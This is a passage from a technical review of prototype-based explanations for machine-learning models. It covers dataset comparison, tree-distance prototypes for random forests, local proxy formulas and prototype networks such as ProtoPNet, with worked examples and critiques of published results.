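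With 50 prototypes and 100 points per dataset, chance alone would produce an average mismatch of about 38 per cent, more than the real mismatch of 30 per cent in the age example. A reader could easily mistake it for a major difference. With two prototypes and the same number of points, the difference of 30 percentage points has a standard error of only 6.4 percentage points and is very unlikely to be due to chance. With 10,000 points per dataset, 50 prototypes would produce a false mismatch of only about 4 per cent.

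Small cells also affect the distances. In the example with 50 cells, about seven would contain no point from B, so their difference in distance would be undefined. The distances are also biased because the prototypes come from A. If the prototypes are 50 random members of A's 100 points, half of A's points are prototypes and have a distance of zero. The mean distance for all of A will then be about half the mean for B, even though both datasets come from the same population. One way to avoid this bias is to choose the prototypes from one part of A and calculate both differences on the rest.

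The definitions of the two differences do not account for sampling error, but an older method does. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) describes a test by Richardson and Weiss for image generators. They divide the training images into k-means cells, assign each generated image to the nearest centre, and test whether the shares of training and generated images in each cell differ by more than chance would explain. They then count the cells that fail the test. With 100 points per dataset and the usual 5 per cent threshold, a cell with a share of 2 per cent fails if the shares differ by about 4 percentage points. With 50 cells, two or three would be expected to fail by chance, so a single significant cell is weak evidence that the datasets differ.

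*MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022), the successor to *MAUVE*, derives how the number of cells, k, should grow with the number of samples, n, when the aim is to estimate one overall difference between two datasets. With a suitable division into cells, the error from using cells instead of the full data shrinks in proportion to 1/k. The sampling error grows roughly in proportion to √(k/n), so the two errors balance when k is proportional to the cube root of n.

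*Divergence Frontiers for Generative Models* (2021) tested four rules for choosing the number of k-means clusters, k, from the number of data points, n, using artificial two-dimensional data. Setting k to the cube root of n worked best with at least 10,000 points, but several rules did about equally well with fewer. The cube-root rule gives about 22 clusters for 10,000 points and 10 for 1,000.

These figures are only a rough guide for explanations, because the theory leaves out constant factors and does not directly cover cells that k-means derives from the data. An overall score can remain useful even when individual cells are unreliable. *MAUVE* uses 500 clusters by default and found that scores for 100 to 1,000 clusters correlated strongly. However, a reader who looks at one prototype depends on the two shares for that cell.

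### Showing only some of the features

A prototype from a table with many columns is long, so Babbar and colleagues use partial prototypes, which show only a few features of each example. This creates a second tradeoff, between the number of features a person has to read and how well those features describe the neighbourhood.

They want features whose values vary little near the prototype and which matter for predicting the label, both for the prototype and for its neighbours. Their score for a feature, compared with one neighbour, is

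score = c₁ × difference in importance rank + c₂ × average importance rank + c₃ × difference in value.

The most important feature has rank 1. The ranks come from averaging over many models that predict almost equally well, so they depend less on any single model. The user chooses the weights c₁, c₂ and c₃. The method averages each feature's score over the neighbours in each dataset, adds the two averages, and shows the features with the lowest totals.

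For example, suppose a credit prototype has one neighbour and three features.

| Feature | Rank for prototype | Rank for neighbour | Difference in value | Score with all weights at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Age of oldest account | 2 | 1 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Number of accounts | 3 | 3 | 0.1 | 3.1 |

If there is room for only one feature, the method shows late payments when the weights are equal. If c₁ and c₂ are zero, only the difference in value counts, so the method shows the number of accounts instead. The number of accounts describes both people more precisely but matters least for the prediction.

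Babbar and colleagues found the same conflict in HELOC when they tried many random weights and showed three, four or five features. The more important features tended to vary more within the neighbourhood, and their importance also differed more between the prototype and its neighbours.

To measure what a partial prototype loses, they order the points in its neighbourhood by distance from the prototype, first with all the features and then with only the chosen ones. They compare the two orders with two scores:

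- Random triplet accuracy is the percentage of randomly chosen groups of three points that keep their relative order.
- Global permutation accuracy is the percentage of points that keep exactly the same position.

The second score, global permutation accuracy, is much stricter than triplet accuracy. If five neighbours have the order A, B, C, D, E and the partial prototype gives B, C, D, E, A, no point keeps its position, so global permutation accuracy is zero. Four of the ten possible groups of three keep their order, so triplet accuracy is 40 per cent.

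On HELOC, both scores fell as the number of features fell. Babbar and colleagues also report that the features they selected varied less within the neighbourhood than random features did. This is weak support for the method, because in this experiment they set c₁ and c₂ to zero and so selected features because they varied little.

A feature that varies little may also be a poor guide to who is closest to the prototype. If everyone in a neighbourhood owns a home, "owns a home" describes them all accurately but cannot rank them by closeness to the prototype. It may not distinguish them from the rest of the dataset either, if nearly everyone there owns a home too. *Alike Parts* (2026), a related method, uses feature importance when choosing prototypes, so that different prototypes draw attention to different features.

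If reading time is fixed, showing more features per prototype means showing fewer prototypes. Four prototypes with four features each give a reader 16 values, as do two prototypes with eight features or eight with two. The HELOC example shows four of each, but all the features determine which cell a person belongs to, including those not shown. Someone can therefore be in Prototype 3's cell without matching any of the four values shown for it.

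### Prototypes from both datasets

For images and sound, Babbar and colleagues also train a neural network to tell A from B. The network learns separate prototypes for each dataset, and the user compares the two lists directly instead of comparing shares.

In one test using mammograms, datasets A and B contained the same number of images of medium-density breast tissue, but the rest of A showed denser tissue and the rest of B less dense tissue. Four prototypes per dataset were enough for Babbar and colleagues to identify density as the main difference, and they reached the same conclusion in five repetitions with resampled patients. They had built this difference into the data, so they could check the answer, but they also knew what to look for. The test would be stronger if the people interpreting the prototypes did not know the difference beforehand.

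Another experiment compared 928 recordings of people speaking two sentences with 864 recordings of machine voices speaking the same sentences. The network learned four prototypes for the human recordings and three for the machine ones, each half a second long. The prototypes suggested that people pause before speaking while machine voices start immediately, and that machine speech is more regular. Babbar and colleagues had not known of these differences beforehand.

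Some of the human prototypes are the silence at the start of a recording. This silence helps a network tell the two datasets apart very well, but it is not a good example of human speech. Prototypes from a network trained to separate datasets show what distinguishes a dataset, which may differ from what is typical of it. The silence could also reflect how someone trimmed the recordings.

The test with the most prototypes used pictures of 30 kinds of office object and 35 kinds of household object. A network that only has to separate the two datasets could match every office picture to the same few prototypes. Babbar and colleagues therefore changed the training to make each picture match one prototype much more closely than the others. With 200 prototypes per dataset, the prototypes included all 30 kinds of office object and 34 of the 35 kinds of household object, but the reader has to look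 through 400 pictures to learn about these 64 kinds.

### What the coverage score measures

Babbar and colleagues rate these sets of prototypes by the area under the coverage curve. For each prototype, they set a threshold at some percentile of all the points' similarities to it. A point is covered if its similarity to at least one prototype is above that prototype's threshold. They calculate coverage for percentiles from 0 to 100 and take the area under the curve, with a maximum score of 100.

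Because the score is defined using percentiles, any prototype used alone scores 50, ignoring ties. They do not discuss this consequence. Exactly 10 per cent of points are above the 90th percentile, however similar or different the points are. In general, a single prototype covers 100 − X per cent of the points at percentile X, which averages to 50 over all percentiles.

With k prototypes, coverage at percentile X is at most k × (100 − X) per cent, which happens when no two prototypes cover the same point, and it cannot exceed 100 per cent. Averaging over all percentiles gives

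highest possible score = 100 × (1 − 1/(2k)).

The score cannot fall below 50 either, because adding prototypes never uncovers a point. It rises when different prototypes have different points at the top of their rankings. The distance between prototypes and the points they represent has no direct effect. Suppose the ages of a large group of people are spread evenly from 20 to 80. Prototypes aged 35 and 65 score 75, the maximum for two prototypes, and are on average 7.5 years from the people they represent. Prototypes aged 20 and 80 also score 75, although their average distance is 15 years.

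For comparison, if the prototypes' rankings were independent, the probability that none of the k prototypes covers a point at percentile X would be (X/100)^k, and the average score would be 100 × k/(k + 1).

| Dataset | Prototypes | Lowest possible | Unrelated rankings | Highest possible | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 7 | 50 | 87.5 | 92.9 | 87.1 |
| Office and household objects | 400 | 50 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 95 |

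The speech score of 87.1, on a scale from 0 to 100, is about what seven unrelated rankings would produce. Babbar and colleagues take the score of 95 for objects to imply that the prototypes are highly representative, but ten prototypes with no overlap would also score 95. The score for 400 prototypes is lower than unrelated rankings would give, probably because several prototypes show the same kind of object and rank the pictures in similar ways. That is not necessarily a fault, but neither score shows that the prototypes are close to the points they represent.

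This reading assumes that the definition is complete, but two other statements in the paper do not fit that definition. Babbar and colleagues give the minimum score as 0, or "approximately 0" in an earlier version, but under the definition a score can be near zero only if many points are tied. They also warn that a network could maximise the score by placing every point close to the prototypes regardless of its content, but moving all the points closer does not change their percentiles. Both statements would make sense if the threshold were a fixed level of similarity. If their calculations used one, the limits in the table do not apply. In either case, it would help to report the average distance next to the score.

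### Checking the explanation and choosing the number

Babbar and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard way to evaluate explanations of how datasets differ. They propose building test datasets with known differences, or checking whether acting on an explanation makes two datasets more alike. They ran the second check on another of their methods but not on prototypes, so their suggestions for improving the artificial speech and pulse signals remain untested.

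They also warn that prototypes may reveal some differences and miss others. They propose correcting the differences already found and running the method again. This works only if the user can change the data. The owner of a generator can do that, but a hospital comparing two groups of patients usually cannot.

For text, they drop prototypes because it is unclear what the distance between two sentences should mean. Instead, they ask a language model yes-or-no questions about answers written by people and by ChatGPT. The model judged 22.6 per cent of the human answers and 93.2 per cent of ChatGPT's to be in formal language. This also compares the share of each dataset that falls into a group, but the groups have names, so the reader does not have to guess what their members have in common. *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (2026) applies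 a similar idea to images. In each of three rounds, a model is given a new random sample of 20 images from each dataset and proposes differences in words. A second step scores each proposal against the full datasets. This method can miss rare differences, since a feature found in one in 100 of a dataset's images is absent from all three samples about 55 per cent of the time.

Their main principle for choosing the number of prototypes is that each should represent a neighbourhood with a single concept or feature. They also note that extra prototypes add almost no computing time, and that the two datasets can have different numbers of prototypes. Their advice to start with too many and remove duplicates also suits differences in share, because a user who finds two near-identical prototypes can combine their cells without reassigning the points. The user must still recalculate the differences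 in distance, because some points now have a different prototype.

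## Standing in for a trained model's predictions

Prototypes that explain a trained model should let a reader guess what the model will do with a new case. Researchers usually test this without readers, using the simple fidelity count described earlier, which is how often the model's prediction for a case matches its prediction for the nearest prototype. The prototypes come from the training data and the cases from a separate test set, so the score measures fidelity on new data. Researchers have tried to raise the fidelity of a short list of prototypes, either by deriving the distance measure from the model itself or by replacing each example with a small formula.

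### Accuracy and fidelity

Some papers compare the nearest prototype's label with the true label instead, which measures accuracy. Suppose there are two classes, the model is right on a share a of the cases and the prototypes are right on a share b, with a + b at least 1. Then

a + b − 1 ≤ share of cases on which they agree ≤ 1 − |a − b|.

If the prototypes and the model are each right 73 per cent of the time, they agree on every case when they make the same mistakes, but on only 46 per cent of cases when their mistakes never coincide. Equal accuracy is therefore weak evidence of fidelity. Prototypes that are more accurate than the model must disagree with it on some cases, so they describe it imperfectly even though they classify better.

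### Distance measured in leaves

Much of this work concerns tree ensembles. A decision tree asks a series of questions about a case, such as whether income exceeds 30,000 dollars, until the case reaches an end point called a leaf. Every case in a leaf gets the same prediction. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, often 1,000, which is far too many to read. But as TensorFlow's *Proximities and Prototypes with Random Forests* explains, Leo Breiman, who developed random forests, found a way to get a distance from them:

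tree distance from x to p = share of trees in which x and p reach different leaves.

Breiman also built prototypes with it by taking the median feature values of a case and its neighbours. In *Tree Space Prototypes*, Tan, Soloviev and colleagues (2016) select real cases as prototypes instead.

In an example forest, five trees each split once on income, at $28,000, $30,000, $30,000, $32,000 and $60,000. The table compares an applicant who earns $31,000 with three others.

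| Other applicant's income | Difference in income | Tree distance |
|---|---|---|
| 29,000 | 2,000 | 0.4 |
| 50,000 | 19,000 | 0.2 |
| 90,000 | 59,000 | 0.4 |

The distance between two incomes depends only on the thresholds between them. Two trees separate an income of 31,000 from one of 29,000, but only one tree separates it from 50,000, so the applicant earning 50,000 is the closer neighbour. Neighbourhoods are narrow where many trees change their output and wide where few do. A feature that no tree uses has no effect on the distance, and neither does a change of units. This also avoids having to decide how large a difference in age should count as much as a difference in occupation.

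For a forest with two classes, the distance also limits how far predictions can differ. The forest's score is the average of the trees' outputs, which lie between 0 and 1. Trees that put both cases in the same leaf give them the same output, and each of the others can differ by at most 1. It follows that

|f(x) − f(p)| ≤ tree distance from x to p.

This is the earlier formula for the change in a model's score, with L equal to 1 for every such forest. If a prototype scores 0.9 and the forest approves cases that score at least 0.5, the forest approves every case within a tree distance of 0.4 of the prototype. With ordinary distance, the same guarantee requires a separate estimate of L, which may be too large to be useful.

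But two cases can get the same prediction from different leaves. On a map of census data based on this distance, TensorFlow found several clusters with the same label, and interpreted them as cases the model labels alike for different reasons. Prototypes from each cluster would show this variety, which a measure based only on predictions would miss. In this respect, tree distance comes closer to being faithful to the model's reasoning. However, cases in the same leaf only have to fall on the same side of each threshold, as incomes of 31,000 and 50,000 do in four of the five trees. Tan and colleagues therefore overstate the similarity when they write that such cases must have the same values for the features important to the tree.

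When all the trees in a forest count equally, tree distance satisfies the triangle inequality, the rule that going from A to C through B is never shorter than going directly. Tan and colleagues state that tree distance can violate this rule, but it cannot in such a forest. If a tree puts A and C in different leaves, B cannot share a leaf with both, so that tree adds at least as much to the distance through B as to the direct distance. Two cases within 0.2 of the same prototype are therefore at most 0.4 apart.

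Deep trees have many leaves, so most pairs of cases may never share one. TensorFlow's example uses 1,000 trees and prints the proximities for 15 pairs of people. Thirteen pairs do not share a leaf in any tree, and the closest pair shares one in 5.3 per cent of the trees. A person who shares no leaf with any prototype is at distance 1 from all of them, and so has no meaningful nearest prototype. The example's conclusion that ten prototypes cover about half of the domain is based on a map, but the ten groups they represent contain only 200 of the 9,769 people.

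### Selecting medoids from the forest

Tan and colleagues look for prototypes that minimise the total tree distance from each case to its nearest prototype of the same class. Their main algorithm starts with an imaginary prototype for each class, at distance 1 from everything, and repeatedly adds the real case that reduces the total most. It compares candidates from all classes at once, so a varied class can receive more prototypes than a uniform one. They have in mind a doctor with time to look at only a few cases of a rare disease that affects very different people.

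*Tree Space Prototypes* (Tan, Soloviev and colleagues, 2020) measures balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies in each class, against the true labels. The table gives this score for the paper's main algorithm with each distance, and for a "supervised" algorithm that adds whichever case most improves accuracy. The number of prototypes is in brackets.

| Dataset | Forest | Tree distance | Ordinary distance | Supervised, tree distance |
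|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.92 | 0.92 (11) | 0.88 (18) | 0.90 (4) |
| Diabetes | 0.72 | 0.77 (4) | 0.68 (3) | 0.77 (5) |
| Predictions of reoffending | 0.56 | 0.57 (15) | 0.52 (51) | 0.68 (5) |
| Heart catheterisation | 0.68 | 0.68 (9) | 0.60 (8) | 0.66 (12) |
| Handwritten 4s and 9s | 0.97 | 0.97 (163) | 0.93 (377) | 0.97 (18) |
| Guitars and mandolins | 0.81 | 0.79 (15) | 0.88 (6) | 0.83 (3) |

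With the main algorithm, tree distance gave higher accuracy than ordinary distance on five of the six datasets. On the digits, it also needed fewer than half as many prototypes, and its most widely used prototypes included a 9 with a hook and a 4 with a closed top, which ordinary distance missed. The exception was the set of guitar and mandolin photographs. Their features came from a neural network trained on other photographs, so ordinary distance may already have measured similarity well. That dataset has only 215 images, so a handful of test cases could also explain the gap.

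The supervised prototypes for reoffending scored 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the forest. If both classes count equally, the inequality above means that the prototypes disagree with the forest on at least 12 per cent of cases. Tan and colleagues recognise that prototypes which outperform the forest may deserve study as a classifier in their own right, but the extra accuracy is a defect for someone who wants to understand the forest.

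The supervised algorithm also shows that a short list can predict well without being representative. On the digits, it matched the main algorithm's accuracy with 18 prototypes instead of 163. But its prototypes lay along the border between 4s and 9s, so a reader would learn little from them about what a typical 9 looks like. The average distance from an image to its nearest prototype was also larger, at 0.61 compared with 0.23 for the main algorithm. A longer list would reduce this distance anyway, so the border cases may account for only part of the difference.

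Tan and colleagues also adapted the distance to gradient boosted trees, in which each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. These trees contribute unequally, so the distance weights each one by how much its contribution to the prediction varies across the data. On the digits, the boosted trees were as accurate as the forest, but the two distances grouped the images differently and produced different prototypes. The prototypes therefore reflect the particular model as well as the data.

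### Stopping without a preset number

In Tan and colleagues' comparisons, each method uses the number of prototypes that suits it best, so the effect of the distance can't be separated from the effect of the number of prototypes. *A-PETE* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2024) limited Tan and colleagues' algorithms to 20 prototypes because longer lists are hard to interpret. On the digits, the main algorithm again reached 0.97, with only 14 prototypes. The 163 in the earlier study may therefore be more than the task needs, although the forests and data samples were not identical.

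On a poster about the same work, Karolczak and Stefanowski report testing the distance more directly by running k-means with ordinary distance and then with tree distance. With 14 clusters on the digits data, accuracy was 0.87 with ordinary distance and 0.97 with tree distance. Tree distance also did better on the diabetes and musical instruments data, equally well on breast cancer, and worse on the other two datasets. A distance taken from the model often, but not always, makes a short list of prototypes more useful.

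A-PETE itself, short for Adaptive Prototype Explanations of Tree Ensembles, removes the need to choose the number of prototypes in advance. It adds prototypes in the same greedy way and calculates how much each one reduces the total distance. After each addition it computes

relative change = (previous improvement − latest improvement) / latest improvement

and stops when this falls below a threshold α, normally 0.05.

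This ratio is the same as the elbow statistic described earlier. The elbow method looks for a large value, where a big improvement comes just before a small one, whereas A-PETE stops at the first value near zero, where two successive improvements are almost equal but not necessarily small.

On the numbers 1, 2, 3, 11, 12, 13, 31, 32 and 33, greedy selection picks 12, 32 and 2, and then starts to split the groups. From the second prototype on, the improvements are 58, 28, 1 and 1. The relative change in improvement first reaches zero at the fifth prototype, so A-PETE returns five prototypes for three groups. A-PETE can also stop too early. If the data form five equally large groups that are all far apart, the first two prototypes bring the same improvement, and the algorithm stops with three groups unrepresented. Comparing each improvement with the first would prevent this early stop.

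On five of the six datasets, A-PETE selected 5 to 19 prototypes and came within 0.02 of the forest's accuracy. Karolczak and Stefanowski call this score fidelity, but the forest scores between 0.66 and 0.99, so they must have compared predictions with the true labels. They lowered α to 0.01 for two datasets because the default gave poor results, so the user still has a setting to adjust.

One of these was COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, on which A-PETE scored 0.32 with 23 prototypes and the forest scored 0.66. If COMPAS had its usual two outcomes here, reversing every prediction would have scored 0.68. Having too few prototypes should not alone make the score so much worse than guessing, so this result suggests a fault in the set-up or a systematic mismatch between the prototypes' labels and the test data. K-means with ordinary distance scored 0.63 on the same data with ten prototypes.

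### Agreement with the forest itself

*Alike Parts*, published in May 2026, measures fidelity to the forest instead of accuracy. It also tries to show the reader why a case and its prototype are neighbours. The method multiplies each feature's importance to the forest's prediction for the case by its importance for the prototype, and highlights the features with the largest products. *This part looks alike this*, the method's 2025 forerunner, gives an example about apple quality in which ripeness, sweetness and size had weights of 0.51, 0.27 and 0.18, and the other four features had almost none. The method keeps features with above-average weight, so the reader compares three values instead of seven.

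When the method selects prototypes, it also adds a term based on these products to the total distance to vary the features that the prototypes highlight. The table shows fidelity with and without this term for A-PETE and for a method that selects the same number of medoids in each class. Logistic regression, a single weighted formula trained to imitate the forest, provides a comparison.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | A-PETE | A-PETE with feature term | Equal numbers per class | Equal numbers with feature term |
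|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple quality | 0.809 | 0.787 | 0.864 | 0.932 | 0.949 |
| Rain in Australia | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.892 | 0.956 | 0.935 |
| Breast cancer | 0.939 | 1.000 | 0.965 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Diabetes | 0.890 | 0.903 | 0.864 | 0.909 | 0.955 |
| Passenger satisfaction | 0.894 | 0.962 | 0.962 | 0.952 | 0.952 |
| Wine quality | 0.655 | 0.760 | 0.786 | 0.798 | 0.867 |

Even without the feature term, prototypes chosen in equal numbers per class imitated the forest better than logistic regression did on all six datasets. On wine quality, however, they disagreed with the forest on about one wine in five. The methods were tuned only for fidelity, so these scores are close to the best each can achieve. They do not show how much fidelity remains when the list of prototypes has to be short, and the results table does not give the number of prototypes behind each score.

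The feature term had no consistent effect on fidelity. Across three selection methods and six datasets, it raised fidelity in seven cases, lowered it in eight and left it unchanged in three. With a second way of calculating importance, the counts were eight, seven and three. A statistical test for an improvement gave a p-value of about 0.068, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. Some gains are also small in absolute terms. If the diabetes test set held a fifth of the 768 patients, the rise from 0.909 to 0.955 corresponds to seven people. The term therefore seems to make the prototypes more varied without reducing fidelity much on average, but it can reduce fidelity considerably on a particular dataset.

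The feature term looked more useful in the 2025 forerunner, where it raised A-PETE's accuracy on breast cancer from 0.488 to 0.798. A year later, A-PETE without the term scored 1.000 on fidelity. The change of measure cannot by itself explain this difference, because prototypes that always agree with the forest must be exactly as accurate as it is, and another method with perfect fidelity in 2026 had an accuracy of 0.939 in 2025. Other settings must also have changed, so the large gains in the earlier study may be due more to a poorly tuned baseline than to the feature term.

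### Formulas in place of examples

Unlike a single example, a local model such as a small linear formula can capture how the output changes within a neighbourhood. *EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) starts with several hundred local models and selects a few "proxies" that together imitate the original model. The local models can come from any explanation method whose output can make predictions.

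Suppose a model predicts that a driver will cost an insurer 500 dollars a year, plus 10 dollars for every year the driver is older or younger than 50. Drivers are between 20 and 80, so the predictions range from 500 to 800 dollars. If an error of 50 dollars is acceptable, three examples can stand in for all the predictions: drivers aged 55, 65 and 75, with predicted costs of 550, 650 and 750 dollars. But the 75-year-old represents drivers aged 20 to 30 as well as those aged 70 to 80, because the model predicts similar costs for both groups.

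Two formulas reproduce the model exactly:

- from 50 upwards, cost = 10 × age
- below 50, cost = 1,000 − 10 × age.

If the acceptable error falls to 5 dollars, the list of examples grows to 30, while the same two formulas still suffice.

The neighbourhood of a proxy is the set of points where the proxy's error, or loss, is at most a tolerance ε. It is like a ball but limits the prediction error instead of the distance between points, so it can consist of several separate regions, like the two age groups that share the 75-year-old. Seppäläinen and colleagues suggest setting ε so that the original model's error is below it on 30 per cent of the training data.

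They choose k proxies by one of three objectives:

- Maximum coverage makes the share of points with at least one proxy within the tolerance as large as possible.
- Minimum loss makes the average loss as small as possible, using the best proxy for each point.
- The balanced objective maximises λ × coverage + (1 − λ) × the proportional reduction in loss from a starting value, usually with λ = 0.5.

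Coverage and average loss can favour different proxies. Suppose the tolerance is 1 and the starting loss is 5. One proxy has a loss of 0.9 on eight points and 10 on two others, while a second has a loss of 1.1 on all ten. The first covers 80 per cent of the points with an average loss of 2.72. The second covers none, but its average loss is only 1.1. The first has the higher balanced score, 0.63 against 0.39, despite its two large errors.

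### Why greedy selection works

Finding the k proxies with the best coverage is a form of the set cover problem, so Seppäläinen and colleagues select them greedily, which guarantees at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible coverage.

The proof depends on diminishing returns: a proxy never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one that the larger set contains. Let C* be the coverage of the best k proxies and C the coverage of the greedy list so far. Adding all k of the best proxies to the list would raise its coverage by at least C* − C, so at least one of them must add (C* − C)/k or more. The greedy choice adds at least as much. Each step therefore removes at least 1/k of the remaining gap, and after k steps

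remaining gap ≤ (1 − 1/k)^k × C* ≤ C*/e.

With five proxies, the greedy list reaches at least 67 per cent of the best coverage, C*.

The same argument applies to the balanced objective, and to reductions in loss or in the distance to the nearest medoid. For these reductions, however, the guarantee allows the remaining loss or distance to be well above the optimum. If the total distance starts at 1,000 and the best list would reduce it to 200, the greedy list is guaranteed to achieve only about 63 per cent of that reduction of 800. That could leave a total of 494, about two and a half times the optimum.

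In practice the algorithm does better than this. Seppäläinen and colleagues compared it with exact solutions on four datasets, choosing five proxies from 100. On average, greedy coverage was 97 to 99 per cent of the optimum. The average loss on the training data was 1.25 to 2.08 times the optimum, but on new data the ratio was at most about 1.2. An exact solution would therefore improve these explanations only slightly.

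### Five local models against 500

The main experiments used six datasets with numerical outcomes and six with classes. Their subjects ranged from used-car prices to particle physics, and their sizes from about 2,000 to 266,000 rows. The original models included neural networks, random forests and boosted trees. Seppäläinen and colleagues define fidelity as the average loss between the proxies' predictions and the original model's, so lower fidelity scores are better.

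On most datasets, about five proxies imitated the model on new data as well as the full set of 500 local models did, and sometimes better. A smaller set can do better because each of the 500 models fits one case closely, including its peculiarities, while the selection favours models that work for many cases. The loss fell quickly over the first few proxies and then hardly changed. Proxies chosen for low loss or by the balanced objective imitated the model best, and the balanced ones also had nearly as much coverage as those chosen for coverage alone.

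Levelling off at five proxies shows that many of the local models were redundant, but those five may still describe the original model poorly, because the full set might also be inaccurate. This was a problem with the Adult census data, where the original model was a neural network. A single linear model had a lower loss on new data than even the full sets of local models, but it covered only about 60 per cent of the points. The local models had higher coverage and a lower loss on the training data.

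These coverage figures favour larger sets of proxies, because a point counts as covered if any proxy predicts it within the tolerance. If five proxies each covered 60 per cent of the points independently, together they would cover 99 per cent, even though none of them was better than the single model. Real proxies overlap more in the points they cover, so the advantage is smaller. Even so, high coverage shows only that the set contains a suitable proxy for most points.

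### Finding the right formula for a new case

The procedure gives each training point the proxy with the lowest loss. Calculating the loss requires the original model's prediction, which is what the reader is trying to guess for a new case. Seppäläinen and colleagues therefore give a new case the proxy of the closest training point by Euclidean (straight-line) distance. They acknowledge the limits of this method and recommend using whatever distance suits the data.

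In the insurance example, suppose the data also record how far each person drives, although the model ignores it. A new driver is 25 and drives 12,000 kilometres a year. One person in the training data is 26 and drives 12,300 kilometres, and another is 70 and drives 12,010. In Euclidean distance, the new driver is 300 units from the 26-year-old but only 46 from the 70-year-old. The procedure therefore uses the formula for older drivers and predicts a cost of 250 dollars instead of 750.

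If we use the three examples instead of formulas, the worst choice for this driver is the 55-year-old, whose cost of 550 dollars is 200 too low. The wrong formula gives a cost that is 500 dollars too low. Formulas fit better than examples when the assignment is right, but they can be further off when it is wrong, because they extend a trend to cases where it does not apply.

Wrong assignments may partly explain the Adult result. The local models did better than the single model on the training data, where the loss determined the assignment, but worse on new data, where Euclidean distance determined it. The local models may also have fitted the training data too closely. Comparing the assignment by Euclidean distance with the best possible one on the same new cases would separate these explanations. Tree distance would be a natural alternative to Euclidean distance when the original model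 is a forest.

### What the reader has to understand

Tree distance and local formulas can both help a short list of prototypes match a model's predictions more closely, but the length of the list doesn't fully measure how hard the explanation is to use. Logistic regression had lower fidelity than the prototypes in *Alike Parts*, but a patient reader can calculate its prediction by hand. Finding the nearest prototype by tree distance requires passing the case through every tree in the forest, so the prototypes' fidelity score includes predictions that a reader could not make from the list alone.

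Someone who sees a case next to its prototype may not understand why the two were matched. An applicant who earns 31,000 dollars could reasonably expect to be matched with someone who earns 29,000 rather than someone who earns 50,000, but the model may match them with the second. Highlighting the features that mattered for both cases partly explains the match, but it requires another method to measure importance, which may itself be unfaithful to the model.

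In an experiment on simulated particle collisions, Seppäläinen and colleagues reduced 500 local models to four. The models distinguish the sprays of particles produced by quarks from those produced by gluons. Each model is a formula with a coefficient for each of seven features, so the four contain 28 coefficients. Four example collisions would also contain 28 values, which makes the two explanations equally long by this count, but formulas and examples have to be read differently. The formulas are more useful to a physicist, who can check that wider sprays count towards gluons, as theory predicts. Someone without that background might find four examples easier to compare.

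The spam email dataset has 57 features, so five full linear formulas contain 285 coefficients, whereas most people could recognise five typical emails at a glance if the original text were available. Formulas with only a few non-zero coefficients would be shorter but might need a larger tolerance.

The reader also needs to know where each formula applies. In the insurance example, "below 50" is enough. But the selection does not require a proxy's points to lie together, so there may be no short description of where that proxy applies. Seppäläinen and colleagues suggest mapping the data so that each proxy's points form continuous regions. A simple written rule for choosing the formula would also help, but it would assign some points to the wrong formula. The fidelity test would have to use that rule rather than an assignment that only a computer can make.

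## Prototypes inside neural networks

A prototype network classifies each case by comparing it with prototypes that are part of the model. A list of those comparisons could therefore describe that part of the model's reasoning exactly, whereas prototypes chosen after training can only approximate a model. In practice, the explanation may show the wrong prototypes, or examples that didn't affect the prediction, and adding prototypes doesn't correct this.

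### How a prototype network classifies

The best-known prototype network is ProtoPNet, an image classifier that Chaofan Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019. It classifies a photograph of a bird in three steps:

1. An encoder, which is an ordinary image network without its final layer, converts each patch of the photograph into a list of numbers.
2. Each class has a fixed number of prototypes, which are lists of numbers of the same length. The network finds the patch closest to each prototype and turns the distance into a similarity score.
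3. A final layer multiplies the scores by weights and adds them up for each class. The class with the highest total is the prediction.

The explanation places patches of the photograph next to the prototypes they resemble, for example two similar beaks. ProtoPNet's score is

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)),

where d is the distance and ε is a small constant. If ε is 0.0001, the score is 9.2 when d² is 0, 2.4 when it is 0.1, 0.7 when it is 1 and 0.1 when it is 10. Each prototype's neighbourhood is therefore like a ball without a sharp edge, and one photograph can belong to several.

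Suppose a network has two classes, sparrow and finch, with one prototype each. The weights are 1 for a class's own prototype and −0.5 for the other one. A photograph has a squared distance of 0.1 from the sparrow prototype and 1 from the finch prototype, which gives similarity scores of 2.40 and 0.69. The total for sparrow is 2.40 − 0.5 × 0.69 = 2.05, and the total for finch is 0.69 − 0.5 × 2.40 = −0.51. A softmax converts these totals to probabilities, giving 93 per cent for sparrow.

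### How training shapes the neighbourhoods

Training adjusts the encoder and the prototypes together. Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2023), in *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training*, trained a version of ProtoPNet that compares whole images. Apart from a small penalty on the final weights, it minimises

classification error + 0.8 × pull − 0.08 × push.

- Pull is the mean squared distance from each training image to the nearest prototype of its own class.
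- Push is the mean squared distance from each training image to the nearest prototype of any other class.

The pull term is the squared error of k-means, calculated within each class and averaged. K-means can reduce this error only by moving the centres, but a network can also move the images by changing the encoder. Suppose a class has one prototype at 5 and two images at 0 and 10. The prototype is already in the best position, and the mean squared distance is 25. If the encoder learns to put the images at 4 and 6, the mean falls to 1. The prototype now appears much more representative, although the two images look no more alike.

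The push term moves images away from the prototypes of other classes, so that neighbourhoods of different classes overlap less. Like the pull term, it does not reward variety within a class. It has a tenth of the pull term's weight, so, leaving classification error aside, a change that adds 1 to an image's squared distance from its own prototype lowers the loss only if it adds more than 10 to the squared distance from the nearest prototype of another class.

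In a step called projection, ProtoPNet then replaces each prototype with the closest encoded patch from the training images of its class, before retraining the final layer. After projection, the reader sees the same picture that the network uses for comparison.

### K-means inside a trained network

ProtoPNet requires special training. Gautam and colleagues' own method, KMEx (short for K-Means Explainer), converts a network that someone has already trained:

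1. Run k-means on the encoded training images of each class to obtain a chosen number of centres.
2. Replace the final layer with a rule that gives each new image the class of its nearest centre.
3. Illustrate each centre with the training image closest to it.

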